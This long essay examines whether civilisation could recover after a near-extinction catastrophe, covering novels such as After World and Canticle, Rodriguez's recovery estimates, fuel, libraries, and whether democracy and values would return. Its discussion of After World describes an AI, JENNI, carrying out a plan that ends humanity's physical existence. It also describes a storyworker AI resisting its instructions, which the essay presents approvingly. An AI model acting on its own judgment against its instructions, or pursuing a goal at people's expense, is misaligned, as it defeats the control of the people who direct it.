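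An AI tells her story. It is one of many "storyworkers" that turn every person's life into a record for a digital archive, and it has read 64,213 novels to learn how. The archive's managers promise that people will continue in a virtual world called Maia, as versions of themselves that are "unable to damage ecosystems". In a review for Strange Horizons, the critic Andy Sawyer notes that the characters' accounts of Maia contradict one another. There are pills, rumoured to taste of grape, for those who would rather die at once, and some people leave on spaceships that don't seem to go anywhere.

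It is also unclear who made the decision. In one account humanity volunteered, while in another people asked a very powerful AI called JENNI for a plan to save the planet, and it produced this one. Someone who asks a machine to protect the environment may expect cleaner power stations, but JENNI may have done exactly what the wording allowed. The managers describe fires as sabotage by people "who could not grasp the big picture". Urbanski explained in an interview with the podcast Imaginize.World that, in the AIs' big picture, humanity is one small part of a world with many species, so losing people's physical bodies should not matter very much.

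The result may well be better for many animals, since species that people were driving to extinction recover and nobody is left to run the factory farms that troubled Baum and colleagues. But it may not be a paradise. Nobody enjoys the balance of an ecosystem itself, and many of the animals in a balanced ecosystem can still starve or be eaten alive.

For the people in Maia, the answer depends on whether they are conscious. A storyworker could use a person's writings, medical data and years of surveillance recordings, all of which it has access to, to write a very accurate account of their life. But writing an account of someone doesn't usually create a person. Urbanski says she wanted readers to decide whether such a story could replace Sen. If the people in Maia are conscious, humanity hasn't gone extinct in Greaves's sense, because intelligent, sentient life from Earth continues. If they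 aren't, Maia is more like Bostrom's civilisation of busy machines with nobody there to enjoy it.

It is no paradise for Sen, who loses her mothers and lives her last years alone, observing a recovery that she will not see completed. The storyworker reports that one of her mothers has smoothed her hair 9,598 times. It first records such details because that is its job, but it gradually becomes attached to Sen and resists its instructions to find a way to save her. This is the novel's best objection to the managers' big picture, because the storyworker, a machine, is the only character who studies a single human life closely enough to understand what is being lost, and it no longer finds that loss acceptable.

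Urbanski finds it comforting that the world will probably go on whatever happens to people, but she doesn't recommend the plan. In the same interview, she distinguished the end of civilisation from the end of humanity and said she still hoped people would solve the problem. An earlier short story of hers lists, in reverse order, the things people tried before they died out. The plan should be compared with those alternatives, and a smaller population that consumed less might have left room for both the forests and Sen.

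### What stories can show

A story can show that several things might be true together. *Canticle* describes in detail how survivors could keep their science but lose the sense to use it well, though people sometimes assume they would keep both. To make this point, Miller only had to make each step believable, without showing that the outcome was likely.

Samuelson found several of Miller's early stories impossible to believe, including one in which primitive people riding flying bats conquer a technologically advanced city. Stories can also hide gaps that would be obvious in an essay. Herbert never has to explain how a ban on computers could last ten thousand years across thousands of planets, because the novel starts after the ban has already lasted that long.

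Fiction is particularly good at showing hardships that more abstract work leaves out. A model of humanity's long-run prospects does not include a washerwoman who loses her mangle, or a farmer who gives part of the harvest to a dead computer. *After World* shows what a catastrophe does to Sen and her mothers, where Arepo's models represent a catastrophe as a change in a probability. Such details do not tell anyone how to weigh one person's misery against the future of a planet, but they make it harder to forget that the misery should be counted.

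Stories are nearly useless for judging how likely an outcome is, because writers choose their plots for other reasons. One is that novels need trouble. A novel about survivors who rebuilt their world, governed AI sensibly and lived well for five hundred years would be dull. In *After World*, Urbanski makes fun of the taste for disaster. One of her characters used to write about the end of the world for people who read such books for pleasure, and the novel describes the genre's answers as "exciting, violent, escapist, bestselling". Sawyer, who has read a great deal of science fiction, concludes that it is no use to Urbanski's characters when their apocalypse arrives.

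Another reason is money. Samuelson shows how closely Miller's stories matched the tastes of the magazines that bought them. John Campbell at *Astounding* liked technology and puzzles, Horace Gold at *Galaxy* preferred satire, and Anthony Boucher at *The Magazine of Fantasy and Science Fiction* wanted careful writing and characterisation. Boucher's magazine published all three of the stories that became *Canticle*. Readers who found only the stories in *Astounding* might have thought Miller expected technology to save everyone.

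Writers also share the fears of their time. *Canticle*, Ray Bradbury's *The Martian Chronicles* and Clifford Simak's *City* all grew out of magazine stories from the early years of the nuclear age, and in all three, human progress can go in circles. The thesis *Fixing the Future* examines how the Cold War may have influenced this idea. If it did, the books are not independent evidence that history repeats itself. Writers react to one another as well. Brin has suggested that he wrote *The Postman* as a rebuke to the many *Mad Max* imitations that seemed to celebrate the violence after a collapse.

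Vivid detail makes the problem worse. In the early 1980s, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would then break off relations. The second group gave the higher figure, though a break after an invasion cannot be more likely than a break for any reason. Each event added to a novel's plot makes the whole plot less probable, but it often makes the story easier to believe.

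Some reviewers thought Samuel Butler meant the chapters on machines to ridicule Darwin, whom he admired. In the preface to the second edition, Butler denied this and called the professor's reasoning an example of "the specious misuse of analogy". That reasoning persuaded the Erewhonians to destroy their machines, although the professor's comparison with molluscs could not show whether the machines would have replaced them. Butler never says whether they would have.

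## Whether survivors could regain industry and science

In *A Canticle for Leibowitz*, people take twelve centuries to make an electric lamp again. Researchers' estimates for a real recovery range from a few decades to 33,000 years, partly because they start from different catastrophes. Ladish (2020) expects a full recovery within a few decades to a couple of hundred years, led by states because individuals lack the resources. Luisa Rodriguez considered a much worse catastrophe in a draft she wrote in 2019 and 2020 and posted online in 2022. In her scenario, the people who remember how modern machinery works die before anyone has rebuilt it, and their descendants become hunter-gatherers.

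The survivors of the imaginary war over superintelligence start from a better position because most of them farm. But they would still need an industrial revolution, and there is only one past example to learn from.

### Many beginnings of farming, one of industry

People in several parts of the world took up farming independently, within about 5,000 years of one another. According to Rodriguez, the leading explanation is that farming needs a mild and stable climate, which came only after the last glacial period ended about 11,700 years ago. Because so many groups began farming once the climate allowed it, she expects survivors would farm again, perhaps within years.

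Industrialisation started only in eighteenth-century Britain. In the conference talk *Civilization re-emerging after a catastrophic collapse*, the philosopher Karim Jebari (2019) treats farming as a robust feature of human culture and industry as a fragile one. MichaelA (2020), in an online post of the same title, reports Jebari's view that industrialisation was something of a "lucky shot". China and Bengal had most of the conditions usually listed as its causes but did not industrialise.

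MichaelA suggests that industry may have spread too fast for anyone to invent it a second time. People in the Americas had thousands of years to develop farming before they met farmers from elsewhere, whereas Britain's machines reached other continents within decades. We should therefore expect to find only one independent case of industry, even if it were as likely to arise as farming. Rodriguez makes the same point, which removes a reason for pessimism but doesn't show that a second industrial revolution would be likely.

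Some earlier societies also came close to industrialising. Around the first century AD, Rome had a growing population, rising coal production, extensive trade and property rights. Under China's Northern Song dynasty (960–1127), people used blast furnaces, printing and water-powered textile machinery, and farm output grew faster than the population. Either society might have industrialised with a little more luck, or both may have lacked something rare that Britain later had.

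Two of the historians Beckstead consulted disagree about this. David Christian told him that some very general aspects of industrialisation, such as learning to use fossil fuels, were essentially inevitable once a species could share large amounts of knowledge and pass it down the generations. He pointed to four "world zones" (Afro-Eurasia, the Americas, Australasia and the Pacific) that had little contact with one another but, in his view, developed along similar lines at different speeds. He also warned that historians are often suspicious of claims that anything was inevitable.

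Joel Mokyr argues that without Europe's unusual scientific culture, no country would ever have developed digital computers, antibiotics or nuclear reactors. Members of this culture did experiments and were willing to question authority. Like Francis Bacon, they hoped to find laws behind natural events, and they wanted to turn what they found into useful technology.

Christian's comparison is better evidence about farming and cities than about industry, since none of the four zones had industrialised before European ships connected them. Christian and Mokyr may also both be right, because they are discussing different things. Chinese smiths burned coal to make iron without modern chemistry. Survivors might get back to coal furnaces and steam pumps by the route Christian thinks inevitable, then stay there because they lacked the culture Mokyr describes. In Bostrom's terms, that would be permanent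 stagnation at an intermediate level.

Mokyr's condition should be easier to meet a second time. David Manheim, replying to MichaelA, argued that earlier societies mainly lacked the awareness that progress in a given area was possible. Anyone who finds the wreck of an airliner knows that people once flew. But a scientific culture also requires people to argue with their teachers and rulers, and a physics textbook can't make them do that. Miller's monks, for example, copied their blueprint faithfully for centuries without testing anything in it.

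### Rodriguez's calculation

To be cautious, Rodriguez assumes that Britain's industrial revolution did need special conditions. She then treats those conditions as arising at random, with the same chance in every year after farming begins. If the average wait is *m* years, the chance that industry has arisen by year *t* is

1 − e^(−*t*/*m*).

Her best guess for *m* is 10,000 years, which is roughly how long it took. If history were rerun many times on this assumption, 5 per cent of the runs would industrialise within about 500 years of the start of farming, and another 5 per cent would take more than 30,000. Her pessimistic version assumes that only one run in ten would industrialise within 10,000 years, about as long as ours took. The formula then gives an average wait of about 95,000 years, and she uses 90,000.

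A constant chance per year is a crude assumption. Large, well-fed populations have more inventors than small, hungry ones, so the chance should rise as a society grows. Rodriguez separately estimates how much each such difference would speed up or slow down a second attempt.

| What would be different | Speed compared with the first time | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Natural resources and leftover goods | 0.5 to 1.5 times | Less accessible fuel, but plenty of scrap and machines |
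| Knowledge | 1.1 to 2 times | Books, and objects to copy |
| Population | 1.1 to 3 times | Hygiene and simple medicine let numbers grow faster |
| Institutions, norms and values | 5 to 10 times | Property rights, honest government, the scientific method |
| Hostility to technology | 0.9 to 1 times | Some survivors may blame machines for the disaster |

Multiplying the low figures gives 2.7, and multiplying the high ones gives 90. (Rodriguez writes that she added them, but only multiplication produces her result of "3–90X".) Dividing 10,000 years by 90 and by 2.7 gives her best guess of 100 to 3,700 years. Dividing 90,000 years by the same numbers gives her pessimistic range of 1,000 to 33,000 years.

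Most of the estimated acceleration comes from institutions and values, an effect she calls very speculative. If they made no difference, a second attempt would be between half and nine times as fast as the first. Her best guess would then be roughly 1,100 to 18,000 years, and her pessimistic range 10,000 to 165,000 years.

There are good reasons to doubt this factor. Rodriguez observes that many norms and institutions with roots in old religions or in Rome have lasted for centuries or millennia, but widespread respect for the scientific method is only a few centuries old. Her scenario also returns people to hunting and gathering, and they would have little use for land titles, commercial courts or open markets for many generations. The faster speeds would be much more plausible for farmers who had kept a town council and a school.

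### Whether people would last long enough

Rodriguez next asks whether people would die out before they recovered. She uses 2019 estimates by Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall of how high the natural risk of extinction could be, given how long humans have already lasted. The survival of the whole genus *Homo* suggests a risk below 1 in 870,000 a year. The shorter record of *Homo sapiens* alone shows only that the risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year.

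If recovery takes *R* years on average, and extinction would take *E* years on average, the chance that recovery comes first is

*E*/(*E* + *R*).

The figures in Rodriguez's draft fit this formula. The table gives recomputed figures for the ends of her two ranges. She considers only natural dangers, so the last column adds a made-up human-caused risk of 1 in 10,000 a year to her lower natural risk.

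| Average time to recover | Natural risk of 1 in 870,000 | Natural risk of 1 in 14,000 | Lower natural risk plus human risk of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 99.99% | 99% | 99% |
| 1,000 years | 99.9% | 93% | 91% |
| 3,700 years | 99.6% | 79% | 73% |
| 33,000 years | 96.3% | 30% | 23% |

Rodriguez's summary puts the chance of recovery between 97 and 99.99 per cent. The upper figure is right if recovery takes 100 years. The lower one should be 96.3 per cent if it takes 33,000 years, and she seems to have got 97 by dividing 90,000 by a rounded 3. The difference is trivial compared with the effect of the other columns. People without industry could not build new nuclear weapons, but they might dig up old ones or open an abandoned laboratory, and even a small yearly risk adds up over thousands of years.

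The formula also assumes that survivors always recover if they live long enough. The 97 per cent is therefore the chance that no volcano, asteroid or other natural disaster kills everyone first. It gives very little information about whether a society without cheap coal, or without Mokyr's scientific culture, could industrialise at all.

Rodriguez has become less confident. When she posted the draft in 2022, she warned that parts of it were probably substantially wrong and said she now thought stagnation somewhat more likely, mainly because of extreme climate change. Global warming might make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers, and temperatures would not return to today's levels for hundreds of thousands of years. She gave no new figure, but by her own calculation, if recovery took 300,000 years, the chance of avoiding natural extinction for long enough would be 74 per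 cent even at the lower risk. The warning also undermines the step that had looked safest, a quick return to farming, because her confidence in it depended on the climate.

### Slower and faster estimates

Jehn (2024) estimates recovery times from how long similar changes took in the past. In the Near East, about 2,000 years passed between the first attempts at agriculture and established farming. For the next stage, Jehn uses a study of 23 regional histories, in which societies typically took about 2,500 years to grow from early farming to the complexity of a large pre-industrial state. Getting from there to the level of the richest modern countries took around 500 years, judging by the falling share of people who worked on farms. These periods add up to about 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500.

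Jehn's estimate is longer than Rodriguez's best guess because it makes no general allowance for books and machines. It is shorter than Rodriguez's figure of 10,000 years without such help because it adds up typical durations and leaves out any wait for the right conditions. Jehn thinks survivors who farmed would be fairly likely to reach pre-industrial complexity again, as China, Europe and the Americas all did, but considers it "quite uncertain" whether they would get further.

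For the 800 million survivors of the imaginary war, the last step matters most. China reduced the share of its workers in farming from about 80 per cent to 25 per cent in 50 years, but it could use technology that other countries had already developed. Jehn thinks a world without any industrial countries would be more likely to need the full 500 years. Libraries would give the survivors the designs, which are part of what China had, but no one would be left to sell them machine tools or train their engineers.

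Some readers of Rodriguez's draft thought she was far too pessimistic. One expected survivors to need at most 100 years to reach something like ancient Athens, and another 100 to build industry from there. He or she argued that most of the time it originally took was spent inventing things, which people with diagrams and old machines could skip. Another reader, who lives in Chicago, was confident that his father, a keen gardener, could soon grow thousands of times as much food as he needed if he had nearby farmland, books, a well, tractors and fuel.

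### Fuel

Fuel is the weak point in the Chicago plan. Lewis Dartnell, whose book *The Knowledge* explains how to rebuild technology from scratch, told the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours that people have already extracted nearly all the easily accessible oil. Survivors might find some in refinery tanks if it hadn't leaked or burned. They could run a few vehicles on alcohol or on wood gas, which many Europeans used during the world wars, but growing the crops to make enough alcohol for even one car takes a great deal of land.

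Coal is less of a problem. Dartnell points out that a lot remains near the surface in places such as China and Russia. Rodriguez gives the example of the North Antelope Rochelle surface mine in the United States, which produced about 100 million tons in 2018. That was twice what all of Great Britain produced in 1850, a century into its industrial revolution.

The comparison shows that the coal exists, but it probably makes the coal seem easier to get than it would be. The American mine uses enormous machines, and railways carry the coal away. People with picks and carts would produce much less, and people on other continents would get none until they had ships and something to trade. Humanity may also burn much of this coal before any collapse, which MacAskill thinks would make recovery less likely.

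Industry needs heat even more than electricity, because people cannot smelt metal, make glass or produce cement without heat. Charcoal can supply it, and Brazilian companies still use charcoal to make a good deal of their steel. After a near-extinction, forests would grow back over abandoned farms within a decade or two, so wood would be plentiful at first.

Wood would become scarce again as the population grew. Economic historians often estimate that an acre of managed woodland yields about as much heat each year as a ton of coal. At that rate, replacing the coal Britain mined in 1850 would have taken about 50 million acres of woodland, nearly the area of the whole island. England was already running short of wood near its towns in the Elizabethan age, which helped push people towards coal. Survivors who relied on charcoal could probably support some ironworks and workshops, but they seem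 less likely to support an industrial world of several billion people.

Survivors also could not go straight to solar panels. The cells need extremely pure silicon, and purifying it takes much the same technology as making computer chips. Dartnell thinks a society would need the energy the panels were meant to provide before it could make them. Mirrors that focus sunlight on a boiler are much easier to make, and so is a traditional windmill connected to a generator. Researchers have found that such a windmill can produce more than 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year, slightly more than the energy an average European uses, counting all fuels. A village with one windmill could therefore have electric light but nothing like a modern standard of living.

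Dartnell has also written an essay on whether people could industrialise without any fossil fuels. Long Now's *How hard would it be to restart civilization from scratch* quotes his answer: "maybe – but it would be extremely difficult." He suggests using wood for heat and renewable sources for electricity. A fair amount of accessible coal remains, so depletion today looks more likely to delay industrialisation than to prevent it. That might be different if the collapse came a century or two from now.

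### Scrap and repeated collapse

Metals are less worrying, because using them does not destroy them. Survivors could melt down cars and girders long before they learned to smelt ore. Dartnell says that even a thousand years later, the corroded frame of a skyscraper would be a very rich ore, which people could process with seventeenth-century methods.

Arepo is less optimistic in the fruit-picking essay, which compares resources to an apple tree that each civilisation strips from the bottom up. Much of the metal in use today might corrode into scattered particles within about 500 years. If people recycled their metal once a decade and lost 5 per cent each time, about half would be gone after 130 years. Dartnell seems right about large buildings, where the rust would stay in one place. Arepo's concern applies better to small objects, sunken ships and rare metals spread thinly through electronics.

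Other materials would be harder to obtain than they were the first time. People have mined most of the sulphur in easily accessible volcanic deposits, for instance, and sulphur is needed to make the most widely used industrial acid. Survivors could get sulphur from pyrite, a common mineral, if they knew enough chemistry.

Rodriguez guesses that leftover goods would help a little more than depleted resources would hurt, though her range of 0.5 to 1.5 allows for either. She is much less sure that people could recover many times. The first survivors would inherit the scrap of the richest civilisation in history, and they might use it up before a second collapse. The models by Arepo and by Blanco and colleagues include this kind of depletion, but they assume its size, so they are not evidence of how large it would be.

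### Books, machines and skills

The world has about 2.6 million libraries. Rodriguez counts roughly 700,000 in countries that have neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally, and 80,000 in countries with very dry regions that a nuclear war would probably spare. It is hard to imagine a catastrophe that left millions of people alive but destroyed every useful book.

James Conant, the president of Harvard, worried about whether survivors could regain industry and science soon after he watched the first atomic test in 1945. He asked the university's librarian, Keyes Metcalf, to consider microfilming the record of civilisation and burying about ten copies around the country. Metcalf drew up a rough plan for 500,000 volumes. They dropped the plan, partly because the news might have caused panic and partly because they thought libraries in small university towns would survive anyway.

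Books might survive for centuries in a dry place, but Rodriguez's estimates for recovery run to thousands of years, so a library would help only if people used or copied its books within the first few centuries. Machines and buildings decay too. Iron and steel objects can last for thousands of years, but reinforced concrete lasts only for hundreds and wooden houses for decades. If recovery started quickly, the survivors could use nearly everything their ancestors left, but if it stalled for a thousand years, their descendants would be much closer to starting from nothing.

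People can also lose a skill even when they can still see what it produced. Europeans mostly forgot how to make concrete until 1824, although the Pantheon was still standing in Rome. Some islanders in Vanuatu lost the ability to build seaworthy canoes and were stuck on their island for generations. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich explains that this can happen in small groups because most pupils end up slightly worse than their teacher, and only a large population reliably produces a few who are better. Eight hundred million people would be more than enough to preserve skills if they were in contact, but perhaps not if they lived in thousands of isolated valleys.

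Another drawback of the libraries, according to Dartnell, is that they mostly explain current methods, which are of little use to someone without the necessary tools. He would like a guide that starts from several possible levels of technology and leads readers up in manageable steps. His own book is only a beginning, since it has 300 pages and gives mathematics a single footnote. He also warns that something cheap in a supermarket may be hard to make, because its low price depends on a vast industry that shoppers never see.

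Still, a small amount of the right knowledge could save centuries. Dartnell once made glass in a weekend from sand, seashells and soda ash. With glass, people can make lenses for a microscope and see the germs that make them ill. The Romans had the materials to do this but didn't know it was worth trying.

Farming is the most important example. Rodriguez thinks survivors who understood crop rotation, fertiliser and simple machinery could farm well enough for each worker to feed five other people, about the level Britain reached in its agricultural revolution. Those five could then become smiths, teachers or chemists. To reach this level, survivors would need seed they could save and replant. Many farms now sow high-yielding hybrids that are unsuitable for this, so Dartnell recommends storing traditional varieties in granaries.

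Old objects can also spare survivors long periods of trial and error. The first precise metal screw thread, which was essential to later machine tools, took 200 to 300 years of improvements to produce, but someone who salvages one good screw can use it to cut many more. In the 1980s, a machinist built an entire metalworking shop from clay, sand, charcoal and scrap. This is strong evidence that the techniques work, though he presumably didn't have to grow his own food at the same time, as survivors might.

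### What kind of civilisation would return

Jebari expects a recovered civilisation to differ significantly from ours. He draws on a debate in biology about whether evolution would produce similar creatures if it ran again, or whether chance events such as mass extinctions would send it in a different direction. Manheim tentatively thinks technological development is more constrained than Jebari suggests. For example, people need good metal to make most modern machines, and they need large-scale industry to produce enough of it.

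These views conflict less than they seem to. Survivors could not skip metallurgy, but they would know about germs before they had steam engines, and could attach generators to windmills of a medieval design. With little oil and expensive coal, they might build their factories beside rivers and forests and make few cars. They would probably end up with many of our technologies, but develop them in a different order and rely on them to different degrees. There is much less reason to expect them to have our laws or morals.

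In 2018, researchers polled the audience of a talk at an effective altruism conference in San Francisco, many of whom knew about existential risk. They asked how much a catastrophe that destroyed all industry would reduce humanity's long-term potential, both with current preparations and after about $30 million had been spent on better ones, and used the answers to estimate how much good the spending would do. Such a poll is a reasonable way to learn what interested people believe, but the respondents, like Rodriguez and Jehn, had no example of a worldwide loss of industry to learn from. One reader of Rodriguez's draft estimated the loss of potential from such catastrophes at around 10 per cent, including the risk that people would recover their technology but have worse values.

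The researcher Haydn Belfield reaches a similar view in "Collapse, Recovery, and Existential Risk", his chapter of *How Worlds Collapse* (edited by Miguel Centeno and three colleagues). He summarized it in a comment on a video by A Happier World, a channel about effective altruism. He thinks a collapse is unlikely to cause extinction or be permanent, though he can't rule out either. He is more concerned with which ethical and political systems would dominate the recovered world, because they might be much worse for later progress than today's.

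## Whether a rebuilt society would have better or worse values

William MacAskill shares Belfield's worry about the politics of a recovered world. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) gives two reasons to think that a catastrophe that killed billions without causing extinction would damage the long-run future. It might destroy today's democracies, and MacAskill thinks the world has more democracy than one should expect from "a reroll of history". He also expects the culture that followed to be less cooperative, less trusting, less impartial and less open to new moral ideas. Like Beckstead, he doubts that people who care about the long run should automatically put preventing extinction first.

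In *Would democracy and good values recover after civilisational collapse?*, a post on an online forum for effective altruists, OscarD (2026) argues that MacAskill and Beckstead are too confident. OscarD considers a catastrophe much like the imaginary war over superintelligence. The question matters to any government considering whether to sabotage a rival's AI project. Sabotage could allow more time for safety research but also make nuclear war more likely, and how bad that risk is depends partly on what kind of society would follow the war.

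OscarD expects survivors to keep or regain democracy and to have values about as good as today's, but is very unsure of both.

### Rerolling history

MacAskill's first reason relies on *regression to the mean*, the tendency for an unusually high or low result to be followed by a more ordinary one. Suppose a class averages 60 on a test, one student scores 90, and half of the variation in scores comes from luck, such as which questions came up. The student will have the same skill in the next test but probably not the same luck, so the best prediction for their next score is 60 plus half of 30, or 75.

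Someone willing to put a number on values could reason in the same way. If today's values score 70 and the average over many reruns of history would be 40, survivors who kept none of today's advantage would be expected to score 40, those who kept half 55, and those who kept nine-tenths 67. OscarD accepts that values would regress somewhat, but thinks people would hand down many of their beliefs, including that slavery is wrong. The 800 million survivors of the imaginary war grew up in today's world, so they would start close to 70. Rodriguez's hunter-gatherers, whose descendants might take thousands of years to rebuild industry, could end up much closer to 40.

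OscarD predicts that a rebuilt society would have similarly good values, but this must allow for a small loss, since even partial regression is a decline. OscarD also agrees with MacAskill that the world would probably be less democratic than it is now. They disagree mainly about how much worse its values would be.

The calculation only works if today's values are above average. People are poor judges of that because they learn their values from their own society and so tend to approve of them. OscarD suspects that the Romans also congratulated themselves on their moral progress. If today's true score is 40, survivors have no advantage to lose, and if it is 20, a rebuilt society would probably have better values.

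OscarD thinks the direct arguments for moral progress are strong enough to overcome this suspicion. They probably are for slavery, because enslaved people objected to it when it was legal, so the case against it never depended on modern opinion. Animals are a harder case, because factory farming on today's scale is recent and later generations may find it as shocking as people now find slavery. Today's values could be unusually good about slavery and unusually bad about animals, in which case regression to the mean would make a rebuilt society's values worse about slavery and better about animals.

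Democracy is easier to measure than values in general, since we can count the countries that hold free elections, and most past societies held none. But nobody can observe other possible histories to find out how democratic the average one is. OscarD suggests that people in a world without democracies would be unlikely to wonder how common democracy is across possible histories, so the fact that people are asking is some evidence that they live in an unusually democratic one. OscarD isn't sure the argument works, and it seems weak, because a subject of an absolute monarch who had read about Athens could have asked the same question.

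Regression also affects only the part of a result that came from luck. If industry tends to produce democracy, perhaps because factory owners need educated workers and educated workers demand a vote, then a society that rebuilt its industry would tend to become democratic again. OscarD thinks it plausible that democracy would have appeared around the time of industrialisation even without Greek or other precedents.

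### Where democracy might survive

Beckstead and MacAskill worry about a catastrophe that hits open societies hard. A nuclear war would devastate the United States and Europe, but OscarD expects China, Russia and much of Africa and the Middle East to suffer about as badly. Soot would be worse in the northern hemisphere. The safest countries would be far from the explosions and would normally export food. A long coast would also help, because the sea supplies fish and keeps nearby land warmer.

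OscarD, relying on answers from AI models, lists the least affected places as Australia, New Zealand, southern South America and possibly South Africa. OscarD also quotes a study that lists Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu as the most resilient to a loss of sunlight. These places are unusually democratic, so a nuclear winter might raise the share of survivors who live in democracies.

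This is a good answer to the claim that nuclear war would single out democracies, though a pandemic might spread quite differently. But it doesn't show that most survivors would live under elected governments. Australia and New Zealand together have about 33 million people, only 4 per cent of the 800 million in the imaginary case. Their governments would also have to cope without imported fuel and machinery, and might have to decide whether to let in ships full of starving people. They could suspend elections even if their countries escaped the soot.

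In response to the point about numbers, OscarD says the most important factor is which society rebuilds industry first and spreads across the world. In *Why Nations Fail* (2012), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson distinguish *extractive* institutions, which let a small group exploit everyone else, from *inclusive* ones, which give many people a part in governing. They argue that inclusive institutions encourage the innovation that continuing growth depends on. If they are right, a few open societies might eventually outgrow many more dictatorships.

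Brian Tomasik, who writes about how to reduce suffering, discusses the same theory in Center on Long-Term Risk's *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* (2013). According to a summary he quotes, extractive institutions can also produce growth while an economy is far behind the technological frontier, which is a problem for OscarD's argument. Survivors would be very far behind that frontier. For generations they would mostly copy machines their ancestors had designed, and a dictator can order people to do that. A dictatorship might conquer its neighbours before open institutions gave their full advantage. Tomasik thinks technology is more inevitable than democracy, because military competition forces states to develop it, and he points to China as an advanced country that is not a democracy.

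Historical evidence gives some support to OscarD's view. *Democratic Resilience*, part of an online review of research on societal collapse, reports that societies in which more people took part in decisions tended to recover better from major catastrophes such as large volcanic eruptions. Eruptions are a useful comparison because they too can block sunlight and ruin harvests, although none in recorded history has killed most of humanity.

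OscarD writes of a society that would "re-colonise the world". A democracy that did so would not necessarily govern other peoples democratically. Britain, for example, ruled India without its people's consent while extending the vote at home.

OscarD also expects memories of democracy to help. If recovery took decades or a few centuries, people in places such as Australia and New Zealand would still know that their ancestors had elected their rulers, and some would want to do so again. OscarD doubts that such memories would still matter after thousands of years.

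Without memories, people would have to invent democracy again. To find out how often this has happened, OscarD had the AI model Claude list 74 major civilisations and score each on how democratic it was and how much it owed to an earlier democracy. OscarD quickly checked the borderline cases by hand. About four civilisations seemed to have developed democracy independently: ancient Greece, ancient India, the Iroquois of North America and Tlaxcala, a state in central Mexico. OscarD concluded that if more than a few dozen independent societies survived a collapse, at least one would probably develop some democratic elements.

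Four out of 74 is about 5 per cent. If each of 30 isolated societies had that chance, the probability that at least one became democratic would be

1 − (70/74)^30,

or about 81 per cent. But on average fewer than two of the 30 would do so, and the other 28 or so might include the one that industrialised first.

OscarD calls the dataset weak evidence, because it is hard to judge how democratic an ancient society was or whether it borrowed the idea from another. The 5 per cent rate may also be too low, because civilisations that inherited democracy from Greece had no opportunity to invent it and arguably don't belong in the total. But the standard for democracy is low. Athens denied the vote to women and to the many people it enslaved, so a society could count as a new origin of democracy without having anything like today's values.

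### Whether fear makes people more authoritarian

MacAskill's second reason concerns the survivors' character. OscarD thinks ruthless people might do best at first, by looting, but that within a few years cooperative communities would probably do better than people who fended for themselves. Solnit's accounts of mutual aid fit this view. But the qualities MacAskill lists don't always go together. A village whose people share every meal may be more cooperative than a modern suburb, yet much less impartial, because it shoots strangers who approach its fields. Tomasik similarly warns that a rebuilding civilisation might control its internal conflicts through authoritarian rule, or through a loyalty that does not extend to outsiders.

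Psychologists have studied whether people who feel threatened want stronger leaders, though they have no data on near-extinction. For *Authoritarianism and Threat in 59 Nations* (2026), the psychologist Lucian Gideon Conway analysed 84,677 people's answers to the World Values Survey. He combined more than 20 questions, about threats such as hunger, crime and war, into a single measure and compared it with people's support for rule by a strong leader, the army or unelected experts.

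People who felt more threatened were more likely to support such rule. This was true on the political left and right, and in every region, after Conway allowed for age, education, income and ideology. The link was stronger on the right and in rich Western countries. But with so many respondents, even a very weak link would be statistically significant. Dolan (2025), in *Fear predicts authoritarian attitudes across cultures, with conservatives most affected*, adds that the data come from a single round of interviews, so they can't show that threat causes authoritarianism. People who already want a strong leader may see more dangers.

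The same survey shows a less consistent pattern when researchers separate the types of threat. Brandt, Turner-Zwinkels and colleagues (2020), in *The Association Between Threat and Politics Depends on the Type of Threat*, compared six kinds of threat with five kinds of political belief among 60,378 people in 56 countries. Of the 30 pairings, nine linked threat to left-wing beliefs, six linked it to right-wing beliefs and fifteen were not significant. The links also varied between countries. On a scale from 0 to 1, Americans who worried most about war and terrorism placed themselves 0.13 further to the right than those who worried least, while in Kazakhstan the most worried placed themselves 0.10 further to the left.

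Of the six threats, deprivation is the most like the survivors' situation. Brandt and colleagues asked whether people had gone without food, medicine or a cash income during the past year. Those who had were more likely to want equal incomes and government ownership of business. They were also more likely to condemn homosexuality and abortion, and to think scarce jobs should go to men before women and to natives before immigrants. If hunger had similar effects after a catastrophe, survivors might share more equally within their own group but become harsher towards outsiders and anyone who broke with tradition. This is compatible with Conway's result, since someone can want both equal incomes and a dictator.

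Other research is also mixed. *The Role of Threats in the Support of System-Justifying Beliefs* reports that 112 of 186 tests, or 60 per cent, confirmed a link between seeing the world as dangerous or competitive and holding authoritarian, conservative or similar attitudes. *Fight, Flight, or Vote Right?*, a review, describes three studies in which threats concerning health care, pollution and finance made people view liberal policies more favourably. *Sociopolitical consequences of COVID in the Americas, Europe, and Asia* reports a survey of 4,364 people in 17 countries. Those who thought the virus more dangerous or their country less stable were more likely to want stronger leadership and accept martial law.

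Experiments can test causes more directly. Winter, Riordan and colleagues (2023), in *Experimentally induced changes in authoritarian submission as a response to threat*, randomly assigned about 300 Americans to read about COVID-19, terrorism or a neutral subject. They answered half of a set of questions about authoritarian attitudes before reading and the other half afterwards. Compared with the neutral text, the COVID-19 text raised willingness to submit to authority by 0.10 and the terrorism text raised it by 0.09, which are tiny changes given that scores typically differed from the average by about 1.5.

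Even these figures need some caution. The text about COVID-19 didn't make people more worried about it, perhaps because they were already very worried. Winter and colleagues also started their analysis from an expected increase of 0.10, based on their earlier findings. When they left those findings out, the probabilities that the two texts had raised submission at all were 86 and 90 per cent, below their own threshold of 95 per cent.

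Their earlier research in New Zealand may be more relevant to survivors, because it followed the same people over time. During the strictest COVID-19 lockdown, people on the left and right were about equally willing to submit to authority. Seven months later, when the threat had receded, this willingness had declined. If fear after a near-extinction worked the same way, survivors might become less authoritarian once harvests were reliable again.

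MacAskill's expectation is therefore plausible, at least for trust in strong leaders and suspicion of outsiders, but the measured effects are small and not all in the same direction. Everyone in these studies also lived in a society with shops, courts and hospitals. Seeing a few headlines about terrorism is far milder than losing nine people out of ten, so the real effect could be many times larger.

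### When a temporary change becomes permanent

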